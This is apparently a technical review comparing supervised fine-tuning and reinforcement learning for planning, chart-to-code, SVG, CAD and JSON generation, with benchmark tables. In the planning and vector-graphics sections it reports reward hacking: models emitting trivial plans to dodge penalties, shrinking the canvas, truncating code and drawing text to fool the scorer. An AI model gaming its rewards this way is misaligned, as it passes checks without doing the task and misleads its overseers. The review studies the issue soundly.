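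The incomplete plan might still work. The message step depends on the hotel step, which depends on the train step, so the steps still run in the right order. If the program that carries out the plan keeps all earlier results, Ana gets the same message, but the plan receives less than half the reference plan's reward.

Because the penalties are large, a single malformed rollout can also make GRPO reinforce imperfect plans that it would otherwise discourage. In a group with rewards of 10, 4, 4 and 4, the three imperfect plans each get an advantage of −0.58. If one of them had contained a cycle, the rewards would be 10, 4, 4 and −10, and the other two imperfect plans would each get an advantage of +0.27.

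Wei and colleagues tested the models on 500 easy and 500 hard tasks and counted exact matches with the reference:

| Exact matches (%) | Easy, SFT | Easy, SFT and RL | Hard, SFT | Hard, SFT and RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 72.3 | 75.6 | 21.3 | 21.8 |
| Qwen3-4B | 76.8 | 77.8 | 24.1 | 25.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 78.1 | 80.3 | 29.5 | 31.9 |

The paper reports an 8.1% relative improvement for the 8B model on hard tasks, which is 12 more plans out of 500, or 2.4 points. With two independent samples of this size, the standard error of the difference would be about 2.9 points, more than the gain itself. The real error is probably smaller because both models answered the same tasks. All six comparisons favour RL, so it probably has a real effect, but a small one. On the hard tasks, moving from the 4B to the 8B model with SFT alone added 5.4 points, more than RL added to any model.

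Wei and colleagues argue that SFT teaches a model to choose the right tools and RL teaches it to connect them. Their edge scores on the hard tasks give this little support. Adding RL moved the 8B model's edge F1 from 0.657 to 0.659 and the 4B model's from 0.627 to 0.621. RL had a clearer effect on the balance between precision and recall. The 8B model's precision in choosing tools rose from 0.925 to 0.937, but its recall fell from 0.896 to 0.873. RL seems to have made the model more selective, which produced a few more perfect plans without making the average plan much better.

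RL training was unstable for the smallest model, Qwen3-0.6B, and Wei and colleagues left that run out of their results. They suspect that the model learned an easy way to avoid the penalties instead of solving the task. The reward allows this because a plan with two tools and one arrow between them contains no cycle and no disconnected part, so it gets 0 even if it is completely wrong. A model that often gets −10 or −2 when it attempts a large graph can therefore raise its score by producing such small plans.

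Exact match is also a doubtful measure of whether a plan works, because it rejects valid alternatives, as *DiG-Plan* (2026), a later study of tool graphs, notes. DeepSeek-V3 wrote the reference plans that Wei and colleagues used, but when they tested it as a planner, it matched only 51.1% of the references on the easy tasks and 8.2% on the hard ones. Either many of its plans are poor, or the references contain arbitrary choices that it doesn't repeat. Even Qwen3-0.6B matched 16.0% of the hard references after SFT, perhaps partly because SFT had taught it those choices. The RL reward favours the same choices, because it scores plans that avoid its penalties only on their similarity to the reference.

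On StableToolBench, the 8B planner with RL solved 59.8% of tasks when GPT-4o carried out its plans, compared with 48.2% for GPT-4 choosing one tool call at a time. This is evidence for planning ahead, but it doesn't show whether RL made the plans more useful, because Wei and colleagues didn't include a planner trained with SFT alone.

### Large gains over a weak baseline

*CARL* reports by far the largest gains. It uses three benchmarks: BlocksWorld, with problems in plain English instead of PDDL; TravelPlanner, which requires itineraries that meet common-sense rules and the user's requirements; and the planning part of T-Eval, which compares tool plans with references. In its main comparison, SFT and RL both start from the released model, without a warm start.

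| Model and benchmark | Released model | SFT | RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, BlocksWorld | 31.2 | 14.2 | 73.8 |
| Qwen3-8B, TravelPlanner | 2.2 | 8.3 | 45.0 |
| Qwen3-8B, T-Eval | 84.2 | 83.5 | 87.3 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B, BlocksWorld | 1.4 | 12.6 | 42.0 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B, TravelPlanner | 0.0 | 3.9 | 5.6 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B, T-Eval | 79.4 | 86.0 | 86.4 |

(The T-Eval figures are F1 scores, and the others are the percentages of plans that pass every check.)

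SFT cut Qwen3-8B's score on BlocksWorld from 31.2% to less than half that, probably because the references contain only the final plan, so copying them teaches the model to skip the reasoning it had relied on. RL scores only the final plan and leaves the model free to reason before giving it.

The model also got much more practice under RL than under SFT. The training sets contain 100 problems for BlocksWorld and 45 for TravelPlanner, which is very little data for SFT. RL used the same problems but generated new attempts throughout. On BlocksWorld, it ran for 150 steps with 64 problems per step and eight rollouts per problem, for a total of 76,800 attempts, or 768 per training problem. At about 400 seconds per step, this took about 17 hours on eight A100 GPUs. The experiment shows that RL can get much more out of 100 problems than SFT on bare answers can, but it doesn't compare RL with SFT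 on thousands of plans or on plans that include their reasoning.

Other work suggests that better supervision would have narrowed the gap. *Teaching LLMs to Plan* (2025) trained Llama-3 to reason about the logic of each action, with feedback from a validator, and reached 94% on Blocksworld. Detailed feedback on errors beat a plain verdict of valid or invalid by 5 points there, and by 15 points on a version of Blocksworld with misleading names. On TravelPlanner, *Agent Learning via Early Experience* (2025) reports that Qwen2.5-7B passed 16.7% of tests after imitating demonstrations and 31.7% after also training on reflections about alternative actions. These studies used different models and set-ups from *CARL*, so the figures can't be compared exactly, but they suggest that 14.2% and 8.3% are low scores for supervised training.

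Independent work supports RL's large gain on TravelPlanner. *Planner-R1* (Zhu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO on 180 queries in a harder version of the task, where the model has to look up flights, hotels and restaurants itself. Before this training, the model passed none of the 1,000 tests. After 500 steps with partial credit for each satisfied constraint, it passed an average of 39.9% over five runs, and longer training reached 56.4%. With a pass-or-fail reward, all five runs collapsed.

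Pass-or-fail rewards worked in *CARL*, probably because its prompts already contain all the travel information. With that information, Qwen3-8B passes 2.2% of the time before training, so about one in six groups of eight rollouts contains a success. R1-Distill-Llama-8B passed none of the 180 tests before training and only 5.6% after RL, which is three more itineraries than it passed after SFT.

*DeepTravel* (2025) gives a better idea of what RL adds to a competent SFT model. After the usual SFT warm start, RL raised the pass rate of its 8B travel-planning agent from 40.0% to 49.8% and that of its 32B agent from 50.0% to 62.8%. These gains of 9.8 and 12.8 points are similar to those of Fan and colleagues and far smaller than the 37-point gap between RL and SFT for Qwen3-8B on TravelPlanner.

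RL on other subjects can also improve planning. *CARL* reports that DeepSeek-V3 solved 44.8% of the BlocksWorld problems, while DeepSeek-R1 solved 98.2%. DeepSeek built R1 on the same pretrained model as V3, using RL and SFT for reasoning. Qwen3-8B scored 73.8% after RL on BlocksWorld itself. Small BlocksWorld problems no longer challenge the strongest models. Fan and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 solved all 48 problems they had chosen to overwhelm classical planners, although it needed about 100 seconds for each. The benchmark is still useful for comparing ways to train small models.

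### A reward for using the constraints

Plain RL is only the baseline in *CARL*. Its own method adds a reward for letting the constraints in the request influence the output. After the model has written a plan, the method calculates how probable that plan was given the full request, and how probable it would have been with the constraints removed:

```
R = R_task + α · KL( π(y | full request) ‖ π(y | request without constraints) )
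```

Suppose a user wants a train that arrives before noon, and the model writes "12:00" as the latest arrival time. If that text has a probability of 0.9 when the request includes the constraint and 0.01 when it doesn't, it adds log(0.9 / 0.01), or 4.5, to the second term. Text that is equally likely either way adds nothing. The weight α is 0.001, so the task reward remains dominant.

For Qwen3-8B, the additional reward raised BlocksWorld from 73.8% to 77.2% (17 more plans out of 500), TravelPlanner from 45.0% to 56.1% (20 more itineraries out of 180), and T-Eval from 87.3 to 88.1. Each training step took about 10% longer. Doubling the rollouts under plain RL took about 66% longer and reached only 75.0% on BlocksWorld.

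Two further experiments suggest that the constraints themselves matter. Removing the goal from the second request instead of the constraints lowered accuracy on BlocksWorld to 70.4%, below plain RL. With Qwen3-1.7B, plain RL failed because no rollout earned a task reward, but the constraint reward still differed between failed plans, and the model gradually learned to solve some problems.

The reward measures whether a constraint changes the output, not whether the plan obeys it, so a model that reacted to "before noon" by choosing only afternoon trains would also receive it. The task reward and the KL penalty have to prevent this, and they do so only while α is small. At α = 0.005, the method still scored 75.6% on BlocksWorld, but at 0.01 its accuracy fell far below that of plain RL.

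### Near-perfect plans from SFT alone

With enough suitable examples, SFT can leave almost nothing for RL to add. In *A Close Look At World Model Recovery in Supervised Fine-Tuned LLM Planners*, Emami, Qiang and Graf (2026) fine-tuned Gemma 2 9B on about 22,000 Blocksworld plans and about 16,000 plans for Logistics, a simple delivery problem. On new problems of the same size, the models reached the goal by legal steps 99.2% of the time. The Blocksworld problems had three to five blocks, and five blocks can be arranged in only 501 ways, so the test problems closely resembled the training data.

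To test whether such a model has learned how the domain works, the researchers stopped each plan at a random step, listed every possible next action, and compared the probabilities the model gave to legal and illegal ones. They did this for models trained on three kinds of plan: efficient plans from a classical planner, random sequences of legal moves, and random sequences that never return to an earlier state.

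| Training plans | Every legal action ranked above every illegal one (Blocksworld) | Goal reached with 6 blocks | Goal reached with 8 blocks | Goal reached with 10 blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From a planner | 9% | 59% | 14% | 6% |
| Random | 80% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Random without repeats | 36% | 53% | 6% | 0% |

The model that learned from a planner wrote almost perfect plans on small problems, but it gave legal alternatives hardly more probability than illegal moves. Emami and colleagues compare this with earlier work on chess, where a model was trained on human games that contained only purposeful moves instead of all the legal ones. The result also fits Wang and colleagues' theorem that SFT copies how often each step appears in its demonstrations. Such a model would be harder to improve with RL, because its rollouts would rarely include a legal move that the planner avoids.

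The models' internal activations partly contained the missing knowledge. Emami and colleagues trained simple linear classifiers on these activations, and the classifiers distinguished legal from illegal actions almost perfectly, even for problems with six to ten blocks. They could also detect whether the arm was empty, but were much worse at identifying which block was on which. So SFT had taught the models a good deal about the domain, though not everything, and their output probabilities didn't fully reflect what they had learned. RL acts directly on those probabilities, so it might align them with what the model already represents, but the study didn't include RL.

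Knowing which moves are legal was not enough either. The model trained on random sequences ranked actions best, yet it reached no goals with six or more blocks. Its training plans had at most five steps and weren't directed at any particular goal, so it had little chance to learn how to pursue a distant one.

### Longer problems and unfamiliar domains

*Chasing Progress, Not Perfection* (Huang, Lipovetzky and Cohn, 2024) compared SFT and RL on problems that needed longer plans than those in the original training data. Qwen2-7B, fine-tuned on plans of 3 to 16 steps from eight domains, solved 99.3% of new problems of that length but only 34.8% of problems that needed 17 to 32 steps. The researchers then trained it further on a tenth of the long problems, using either SFT or RL, and tested it on the rest. SFT raised the score to 37.7% and RL to 41.5%.

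Both methods had the same additional problems, so new data cannot explain the 3.8-point difference, about 55 of 1,440 problems. RL had both a functional reward and partial credit from the reference. A valid plan scored 1, and an invalid plan scored the length of its longest run of consecutive actions shared with the reference, divided by the reference's length.

Domains missing from the training data are much harder. None of Belcamino and colleagues' models, with or without RL, solved any of 500 problems from two new domains. The plans had correct syntax, and relatively few of their steps broke a precondition, but they looped or wandered without approaching the goal. Huang and colleagues found a similar effect from supervised training on more varied prompts. When they shuffled the sentences describing each problem, the share of plans with only legal steps in two new domains rose from 20.1%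 to 75.5%, but still none reached the goal.

RL did better in that study, solving 12.5% of the problems in the new domains. This is encouraging but may be fragile, because the score was again 0% when the same RL was applied to a model that had also learned to mark and correct its mistakes.

A change of format is easier to handle than a change of domain. Fan and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B only on problems written in PDDL. After RL, its success rate was 95.5% in PDDL, 92.5% on the same problems in JSON and 84.0% in plain English.

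The models in *CARL* gained little on new tasks. Qwen3-8B completed 21.9% of the household tasks in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation, before training, 18.8% after RL on BlocksWorld, and 21.1% after RL with the constraint reward. On TripCraft, a more demanding travel benchmark, the released model met 17.3% of the users' individual requirements. RL on TravelPlanner raised this to 23.2%, or 27.3% with the constraint reward, but only 0.2% and 1.1% of the complete itineraries passed, respectively.

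## Can more demonstrations remove the plateau in chart-drawing code?

Emami and colleagues' Blocksworld models were close to perfect because their training examples covered almost every small problem. Charts vary too much for examples to cover them this well. In chart-to-code generation, a model sees a picture of a chart and writes a program that draws the same chart. Developers can produce millions of training examples, because running any plotting program produces the matching picture. In *Breaking the SFT Plateau*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2025) used such examples to measure how far SFT improves with more data, then tried RL on the model that had stopped improving.

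### SFT on up to 2.8 million charts

Chen and colleagues took tables from scientific papers and had Gemini 2.5 Flash write programs to plot them with matplotlib, a widely used Python library. A very simple program of this kind looks like this:

```python
plt.bar(["2023", "2024", "2025"], [40, 52, 75])
plt.title("Rail passengers")
plt.ylabel("Millions")
```

Removing programs that crashed left about three million pairs of pictures and programs, covering 24 chart types. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that reads both images and text, was fine-tuned on six sets ranging from 200,000 to 2.8 million pairs.

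The main test was 600 charts from *ChartMimic* (2024), a benchmark that gives two scores out of 100. The low-level score averages how well the text, layout, chart types and colours match the reference. The high-level score is GPT-4o's rating of how similar the generated chart looks to the reference.

Both scores rose steeply up to 400,000 examples, then slowly up to 1.6 million. Increasing the number of examples from 2 million to 2.8 million improved neither score. The final SFT model scored 73.0 and 77.6.

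Poor demonstrations can't explain this plateau, because each reference program draws exactly the picture the model is given. The model may be too small, or it may misread the pictures. It may also use capacity to predict arbitrary choices that the picture doesn't show, such as whether the program stored its data in a list or a dictionary. Chen and colleagues attribute the plateau to the equal weighting of tokens in the SFT loss, but their experiment doesn't separate these explanations.

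The flat part of the curve also covers only about half a doubling, from 2 million examples to 2.8 million. If every doubling still added one point, this step would add half a point, which is hard to detect with 600 test charts. But progress that slow is little better than none for a developer. The full SFT run took 960 GPU hours, so the last 800,000 examples took about 270 of them.

Different data might raise the plateau. SFT on the dataset of ChartCoder, an earlier chart model, gave scores of only 68.5 and 68.0, although that dataset is also much smaller. All 2.8 million programs came from one language model, and Chen and colleagues tested only a 7B student model. Their result shows that more examples of the same kind stopped helping at that size, but it doesn't set a limit for larger models or more varied programs.

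### Scoring the program and the picture

For RL, Chen and colleagues used GRPO with eight rollouts per chart and three rewards.

The text reward compares the generated program with the reference after converting both to a standard form so that differences in coding style don't count. Data values have a weight of 0.4 and match if they are within 5% of the reference. Chart type has a weight of 0.3 and must match exactly. Layout, titles and labels have a weight of 0.1 each, with partial credit for titles and labels that are nearly right.

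The execution reward is 1 if the program runs and 0 if it crashes. In the first stage of RL, it has half the weight of the text reward.

Suppose the model reproduces the rail chart but reads the three values as 41, 52 and 57. The first is close enough to count as a match, but the last is wrong because its digits are swapped. If the data score is the share of values that match, the text reward is 0.4 × 2/3 + 0.6, or 0.87. Adding 0.5 because the code runs gives a total of 1.37 out of a possible 1.5. A line chart with all the right values would get 1.2.

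The image reward comes from a judge model, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, which compares the picture the generated program draws with the original. It gives up to 20 points each for chart types, text, data and style, and up to 10 each for layout and clarity. A program that draws nothing gets zero. The judge model can detect a legend that covers part of the data, which the text reward cannot.

Rendering each chart and running a 72-billion-parameter judge take a lot of computation. Chen and colleagues therefore trained in two stages, first with the text and execution rewards, then with all three rewards on a smaller set of charts.

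### Gains from RL, and a second plateau

| Training | Programs that run | Low-level score | High-level score | GPU hours for RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.2% | 44.6 | 41.6 | – |
| SFT | 93.2% | 73.0 | 77.6 | – |
| RL with text reward, no SFT | 93.8% | 65.6 | 62.3 | not reported |
| SFT, then text reward (22,000 charts) | 97.0% | 78.1 | 82.7 | 240 |
| SFT, then image reward (22,000 charts) | 97.4% | 79.1 | 84.0 | 1,344 |
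| SFT, then text (22,000), then text and image (5,500) | 96.5% | 78.6 | 83.8 | 576 |
| SFT, then text (22,000), then text and image (11,000) | 97.5% | 79.5 | 83.8 | 912 |

Chen and colleagues' main result is the model that used 5,500 charts in the second stage. It gained 5.6 points on the low-level score and 6.2 on the high-level score, roughly matching GPT-4o (79.0 and 83.5). On ReachQA, another set of charts, its high-level score rose from 80.0 to 89.9.

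Training with the text reward produced most of the gain on ChartMimic and took 240 GPU hours, less than training on the last 800,000 SFT examples. The image reward alone did slightly better than the text reward alone, but took more than five times as long.

RL without SFT did much worse. The model learned to write programs that run, but their charts were less accurate than the SFT model's. In this experiment, a few tens of thousands of RL examples could not replace millions of demonstrations.

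RL soon plateaued too. The average of the two scores rose by about five points in the first stage and levelled off by 22,000 charts. The second stage added about 1.5 points and had almost levelled off by 11,000 charts. The paper's title is therefore accurate in a limited sense, because RL moved the model to a higher plateau.

### How much of the gain is due to RL?

Some of the improvement comes from fewer crashes. If a crashed program scores zero on both measures, the SFT model's programs that ran averaged 78.4 and 83.3. Raising the share that run from 93.2% to 96.5%, with no other change, would add about 2.6 and 2.8 points, nearly half of the gain. A developer could probably get some of those points without RL by asking for another program whenever one crashes.

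The RL examples were also better than the SFT examples. Chen and colleagues started with 130,000 pairs and kept 45,000 whose chart types and data formats suited the text reward. They then used GPT-4.1 mini to remove pictures with faults such as overlapping text, which left about 33,000 pairs. The paper doesn't report the obvious control of continuing SFT on the same 33,000 pairs.

Two of the paper's other experiments come close to testing this. The first used Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of outputs to make the preferred one more likely relative to the rejected one. The preferred outputs were correct programs, and the rejected ones were copies in which GPT-4.1 had changed two or three details. With a dataset of similar size, DPO reached only 74.0 and 78.9. This suggests that the SFT model had little left to learn from the clean references, although DPO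 differs from SFT and the inserted errors may differ from the model's own.

In the other experiment, they ran RL on ChartCoder's data instead of their own and reached 76.5 and 81.2. RL kept about 60% of its gain without the specially selected charts, so the selection seems to matter but probably isn't the main cause of the gain.

The rewards also resemble the test, so a model could learn to score well without drawing better charts. The text reward and the low-level score both check text, layout and chart type, and the judge's instructions closely follow those that *ChartMimic* gives GPT-4o. However, each reward also improved the score it resembles less. The text reward raised GPT-4o's rating by 5.1 points, and the image reward raised the low-level score by 6.1. These gains are hard to explain unless the charts became more accurate.

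Chen and colleagues also tried rewards based on DINOv2, a vision model that measures how similar two pictures are without a list of criteria. The scores rose by 2.5 and 2.2 points, compared with 4.8 and 4.3 for the 72B judge in the same experiments. The judge may do better because it detects finer details, or because its criteria match the benchmark's. On 200 charts rated by people, the judge's scores agreed with the human ratings better than DINOv2's did, which supports the first explanation.

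### Other ways past the SFT score

A very large SFT stage may not be necessary. In *Chart Specification*, He, Dai and colleagues (2026) applied GRPO directly to the same released model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, using only 4,000 charts. Their model scored 80.6 and 84.2 on ChartMimic, while Chen and colleagues' model trained with RL but no SFT scored 65.6 and 62.3.

Several differences could explain this. He and colleagues had the model reason before writing the program. They chose the charts to balance 55 combinations of coordinates, data format and composition, so that common bar charts would not dominate. Under their reward, a program must run and have the right chart type and arrangement of panels before it can earn most of the points for axes, data series and values. For some chart types, they read the values from the finished plot, so a program can calculate its data in any way.

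The two sets of scores may not be fully comparable. He and colleagues measured 52.1 and 63.2 for the released model, while Chen and colleagues measured 44.6 and 41.6. He and colleagues also list a low-level score of 77.4 for ChartCoder, which Chen and colleagues correct to 72.5. Even allowing for a difference of several points, the result is well above that of Chen and colleagues' RL without SFT.

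*Self-Distillation Policy Optimization via Visual Feedback* (Dong, 2026) offers a better-controlled comparison. All the methods start from Qwen3-VL-8B and use the same training set for each task, with about 160,000 charts for one task and web pages for the other.

| Training | Charts, low-level | Charts, high-level | Web pages, overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.9 | 72.9 | 72.1 |
| SFT | 69.9 | 77.2 | 77.0 |
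| GRPO | 72.6 | 79.7 | 80.0 |
| Self-distillation from the reference | 73.9 | 80.1 | 78.6 |
| Dong's combined method | 74.8 | 82.3 | 82.6 |

GRPO beat SFT by about 2.5 points on charts and 3 on web pages, without better examples. But self-distillation, which uses no reward, beat GRPO on charts. In self-distillation, the model writes a program, and a copy of the model that can see the reference program assigns probabilities to every possible next token at each position. Training moves the model's probabilities towards the copy's. Like DAgger, this gives detailed guidance on the model's own text. Part of RL's advantage over SFT may therefore come from training on the model's own outputs, and the reward may contribute less than people usually assume.

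The combined method shows the copy the finished picture and a list of visual faults instead of the reference. It traces each fault to the lines of code that drew the affected part, gives those lines more weight, and adds a GRPO reward. On average, it matched GRPO's final performance with about 29% of the rollouts. The best results on both tasks came from combining RL with detailed feedback on individual tokens.

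Researchers also disagree about the best reward for charts. *CharTide* (2026) criticises rule-based comparison as too rigid and model judges as too subjective. It instead tests whether questions about the original chart can be answered correctly from the generated one. This is closer to a functional reward, because people use charts to find things out.

### Vector graphics

Rendering also provides a reward for SVG, a text format that describes a picture as shapes, such as circles and curves. In *Rendering-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Vector Graphics Generation*, Rodriguez, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained models to turn a picture into SVG code. They used 1.7 million examples for SFT and about 16,000 pictures for RL, with 64 rollouts per picture, or about a million in all.

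Their reward compares the rendered SVG with the original by pixels, by edges and by overall appearance, and adds credit for short code. These are the results for Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 500 difficult pictures:

| Training | Pixel error | Average length compared with the reference |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.10 | 765 tokens shorter |
| SFT | 8.60 | 2,800 tokens longer |
| SFT, then RL | 4.01 | 248 tokens longer |

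RL without SFT reached an error of 14.23 in a separate experiment. As with Chen and colleagues' charts, it improved the released model but performed much worse than SFT.

RL cut the SFT model's pixel error by more than half and removed most of the excess code. VTracer, a conventional tracing program, has an error of 4.25, but its code is about 12,900 tokens longer than the reference. The trained model is valuable because it combines accuracy with compact code that people can edit.

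This experiment doesn't show that SFT had reached a plateau, because Rodriguez and colleagues didn't vary the amount of SFT data. They also used complex pictures for both RL and the test, while the SFT data was mostly simpler icons and logos. Further SFT on the complex pictures might have closed some of the gap.

How closely the reward matches the test matters less here than one might expect. In experiments with the 3B model, a reward based only on pixel distance gave a pixel error of 4.77, and one based only on overall appearance gave 4.90, almost as low, even though it didn't measure pixel distance directly.

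RL had mixed results on unfamiliar kinds of pictures. It reduced the 7B model's pixel error from 6.39 to 4.93 on emojis and from 7.71 to 4.73 on fonts, but increased it from 6.16 to 7.38 on icons. On all three sets, a measure of overall visual similarity improved but a measure of local structure got worse. Rodriguez and colleagues attribute the icon result to thin black lines, because shifting them slightly changes many pixels.

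Comparing pictures doesn't prevent reward hacking. Rodriguez and colleagues describe three cases:

- The model declared a canvas of one unit by one unit. The scorer shrank the original to match, so almost all the detail disappeared and the two pictures looked alike. The researchers fixed this by always rendering at the original's size.
- The reward for short code led the model to write less and less until its output became unusable. Giving this reward a low weight at first, and raising it later, made training more stable.
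- When the input was a written description, the model drew the words of the description in the picture. This raised the score from a model that compares pictures with text. The researchers removed text elements before scoring and added another judge.

### Computer-aided design

Engineers use computer-aided design (CAD) programs to describe three-dimensional parts. In *cadrille*, Kolodiazhnyi, Tarasov and colleagues (2025) trained a 2B-parameter model to write Python code that rebuilds a part from pictures or from points on its surface. For SFT, they used about a million programs that another program had generated.

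For RL, they switched to parts designed by people, from the DeepCAD and Fusion360 collections. The reward is ten times the overlap between the generated part and the original, or −10 if the code doesn't produce a valid part. Overlap is the volume the two parts share divided by the total volume they cover together, so it is 1 for a perfect copy.

This reward needs the original shape but no reference program. That is useful for Fusion360, which SFT can't use because it has no programs in a suitable format. *Ortho2CAD* (2026), which rebuilds parts from technical drawings, gives the same reason for using RL.

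Kolodiazhnyi and colleagues also added the DeepCAD programs to the SFT data, which provides part of the control missing from the chart study. The table gives average overlap in percent when the model works from pictures. CC3D contains scans of real objects and was not used in training.

| Training | DeepCAD | Fusion360 | CC3D | Invalid parts on CC3D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on generated programs | 86.1 | 77.6 | 56.1 | 7.7% |
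| SFT on generated and DeepCAD programs | 85.6 | 75.2 | 53.1 | 6.0% |
| SFT, then DPO | 86.9 | 78.5 | 56.0 | 3.9% |
| SFT, then online RL | 92.2 | 84.6 | 65.0 | 0.1% |

The additional demonstrations reduced overlap on all three sets. The researchers attribute the drop to differences in how people and the automatic generator build parts. DeepCAD programs use operations that never occur in the generated ones, such as extending a shape equally in both directions. SFT on the mixture trains the model to imitate both styles, while RL lets the model keep its own style and learn only from the resulting shape.

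The control is inexact because the researchers mixed the DeepCAD programs into SFT from the start instead of adding them in a later stage, and because RL also used the Fusion360 shapes. Still, the gain from RL was large even on CC3D.

The DPO result suggests that training on fresh attempts matters. DPO learned from pairs of the model's own programs, ranked by the same reward. But the researchers sampled these programs in advance and only once, halfway through training, replaced the model that DPO compares against. DPO roughly halved the share of invalid parts on Fusion360 and CC3D but barely changed the overlap. Online RL, which sampled new programs throughout training, improved both.

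## Does reinforcement learning help with JSON and tool calls?

Many programs can draw the same chart or build the same part, so a model trained with RL can find correct solutions that differ from the reference. JSON extraction and single tool calls allow fewer alternatives, because most fields have one right value. RL has helped most where models still break the format, or where a program can check a value but nobody has written reference outputs. Where good references exist, SFT has done as well as RL or better in the most carefully controlled comparisons.

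### One misplaced bracket

Suppose a booking tool publishes this schema:

```json
{
  "type": "object",
  "properties": {
    "to":    {"type": "string"},
    "seats": {"type": "integer", "minimum": 1},
    "class": {"enum": ["first", "second"]}
  },
  "required": ["to", "seats", "class"],
  "additionalProperties": false
}
```

A valid output is an object with exactly these three fields, a whole number of seats, and one of the two classes. All four of these rollouts fail:

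| Rollout | Output | Pass or fail | Share of correct tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | `{"to": "Turin", "seats": 2}, "class": "second"}` | 0 | 0.93 |
| B | `{"to": "Turin", "seats": "2", "class": "second"}` | 0 | 0.92 |
| C | `{"to": 7, "seats": "two", "class": "third"}` | 0 | 0.77 |
| D | `Two seats to Turin` | 0 | 0 |

Every value in A is right, but a bracket closes the object too early, so the text doesn't parse. A pass-or-fail reward gives A the same score as D, which leaves the model nothing to learn from. Larger schemas create many more chances for this kind of mistake. The schemas that Lu and colleagues collected average about 36,000 characters and 17 levels of nesting.

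The last column approximates the score from their fine-grained validator, counting each bracket, comma, colon, name and value as one token. The validator divides the number of correct tokens by the total. If the text doesn't parse, it splits the text at the error, pads the break, and checks what follows, so later fields can still earn credit after a bad bracket.

This score gives so much credit for form that C gets 0.77 for its correct brackets and field names, despite having no usable value. However, the training method doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so unlike GRPO, it wouldn't exaggerate the tiny difference between A and B.

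### RL without reference outputs

Lu and colleagues' method, Schema Reinforcement Learning, combines the validator's score with one from a reward model that they keep training alongside the policy. Their benchmark, SchemaBench, has three main tasks. In "Complex", the model must produce any JSON that satisfies a difficult schema. "Custom" adds instructions in words, such as encoding a given phrase in base64. In "Escape", the model must insert a string full of backslashes and quotation marks without breaking the JSON.

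| Correct outputs (%) | Complex | Custom | Escape | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 8B | 64.3 | 33.1 | 12.0 | 36.5 |
| with SFT | 74.6 | 46.6 | 60.6 | 60.6 |
| with RL | 90.5 | 78.7 | 69.9 | 79.7 |
| Llama-3.2 3B | 49.8 | 27.3 | 8.4 | 28.5 |
| with SFT | 71.7 | 45.5 | 52.2 | 56.5 |
| with RL | 82.3 | 66.1 | 69.1 | 72.5 |

RL beat SFT by 19 points on the larger model and 16 on the smaller one, but the two methods used different data. The researchers couldn't produce enough valid outputs for their schemas, either with automatic generators or by prompting models, so they used 62,000 examples from existing chat and tool-use datasets for SFT. For RL, they could use SchemaBench's own 37,000 training schemas, because a validator can check an output without a reference. This advantage is probably smaller now that stronger models could write many of the missing references and the validator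 could filter out invalid ones.

Part of RL's lead may also come from reasoning. During RL, the model wrote comments explaining each field, which the validator ignored. In short runs with the 3B model, pass-or-fail RL raised the overall score from 28.5% to 31.2%. Adding the fine-grained validator raised it to 35.6%, and adding the comments instead raised it to 44.9%.

The results on tool calls are mixed. On the live part of the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, the 8B model scored 70.1% after RL and 52.7% after SFT, but the 3B model scored 57.0% after RL and 64.1% after SFT. The two 8B models tied at 72.1% on simple calls. They differed most on requests that none of the tools could handle, where the RL model correctly declined 66% of the time and the SFT model 25%.

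### Does the model learn form before content?

Hu and Wu (2025), in *RL-Struct*, trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO to write recipes as JSON with a fixed set of fields. Their reward adds up these parts:

- 1 if the text parses
- 1 if every required field name appears
- up to 0.4 for putting the JSON in a marked code block
- up to 0.5 for overlap with the words of the reference
- a very small penalty for an unsuitable length

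They then removed the three rewards for form, one at a time:

| Training | Parses | Structure correct | Content score |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 72.1% | 65.4% | 80.0% |
| RL, full reward | 92.1% | 89.7% | 84.5% |
| RL without the parsing reward | 68.3% | 85.2% | 83.0% |
| RL without the field-name reward | 90.5% | 45.6% | 85.0% |
| RL without the code-block reward | 88.2% | 87.1% | 84.2% |

The parsing and field-name rewards mainly improved what they measured. Without the parsing reward, the model's output parsed less often than after SFT, and without the field-name reward, the model wrote valid JSON with missing fields. The content score hardly changed in any of these runs. Hu and Wu don't report a run without the content reward, so the ablation can't show whether that reward caused the 4.5-point gain over SFT.

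During training, the parsing score rose quickly in the first 100 steps, and the content score rose more slowly over the next 150. Hu and Wu describe this as a curriculum that emerges by itself. But they chose to weight the scores in favor of form, with parsing and field names together worth four times as much as content. A run with equal weights would be a better test of whether the curriculum emerges by itself.

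The SFT baseline is suspiciously weak, since more than a quarter of its recipes didn't parse. By contrast, *STAGE* (Ahn, Son and Yu, 2026) reports that Qwen3-4B, without any further training, produced unparseable output on only 0.1% of 851 extraction tasks, whose outputs averaged about 1,000 tokens. The tasks and prompts differ, but a competent SFT model would probably have left much less for RL to fix.

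In *Think Inside the JSON*, Agarwal, Joshi and Rojkova (2025) trained a 1.5B model with GRPO and then SFT, the reverse of the usual order. The resulting model filled in 62.4% of fields correctly on average, compared with 41.4% for the much larger DeepSeek-R1. However, they didn't test either stage alone, and DeepSeek-R1 wasn't trained on their documents. Their main reward averages the share of matching fields with the similarity in length, so an output of the right length with every value wrong still gets 0.5.

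### When SFT on the same examples does better

Feng, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *SO-Bench*, provide the clearest evidence against RL for extraction. Their benchmark asks models to read a screen, photograph, document or chart and fill in a JSON schema. They trained a 3B model with this reward:

```
R = −0.1           if the output is not valid JSON
R = α · FMA²       otherwise
α = 1 if the output follows the schema, 0.8 if it does not
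```

Field matching accuracy (FMA) is the share of the reference's fields that the output matches. An output that follows the schema gets a reward of 0.25 if it matches half the fields and 0.81 if it matches 90%. Breaking the schema reduces these rewards to 0.20 and 0.65, so the reward depends much more on correct values than on following the schema.

| Training | Follows the schema | Fields correct | Whole output correct |
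|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 58.7% | 45.6% | 4.4% |
| RL on 14,000 examples | 72.0% | 47.1% | 4.9% |
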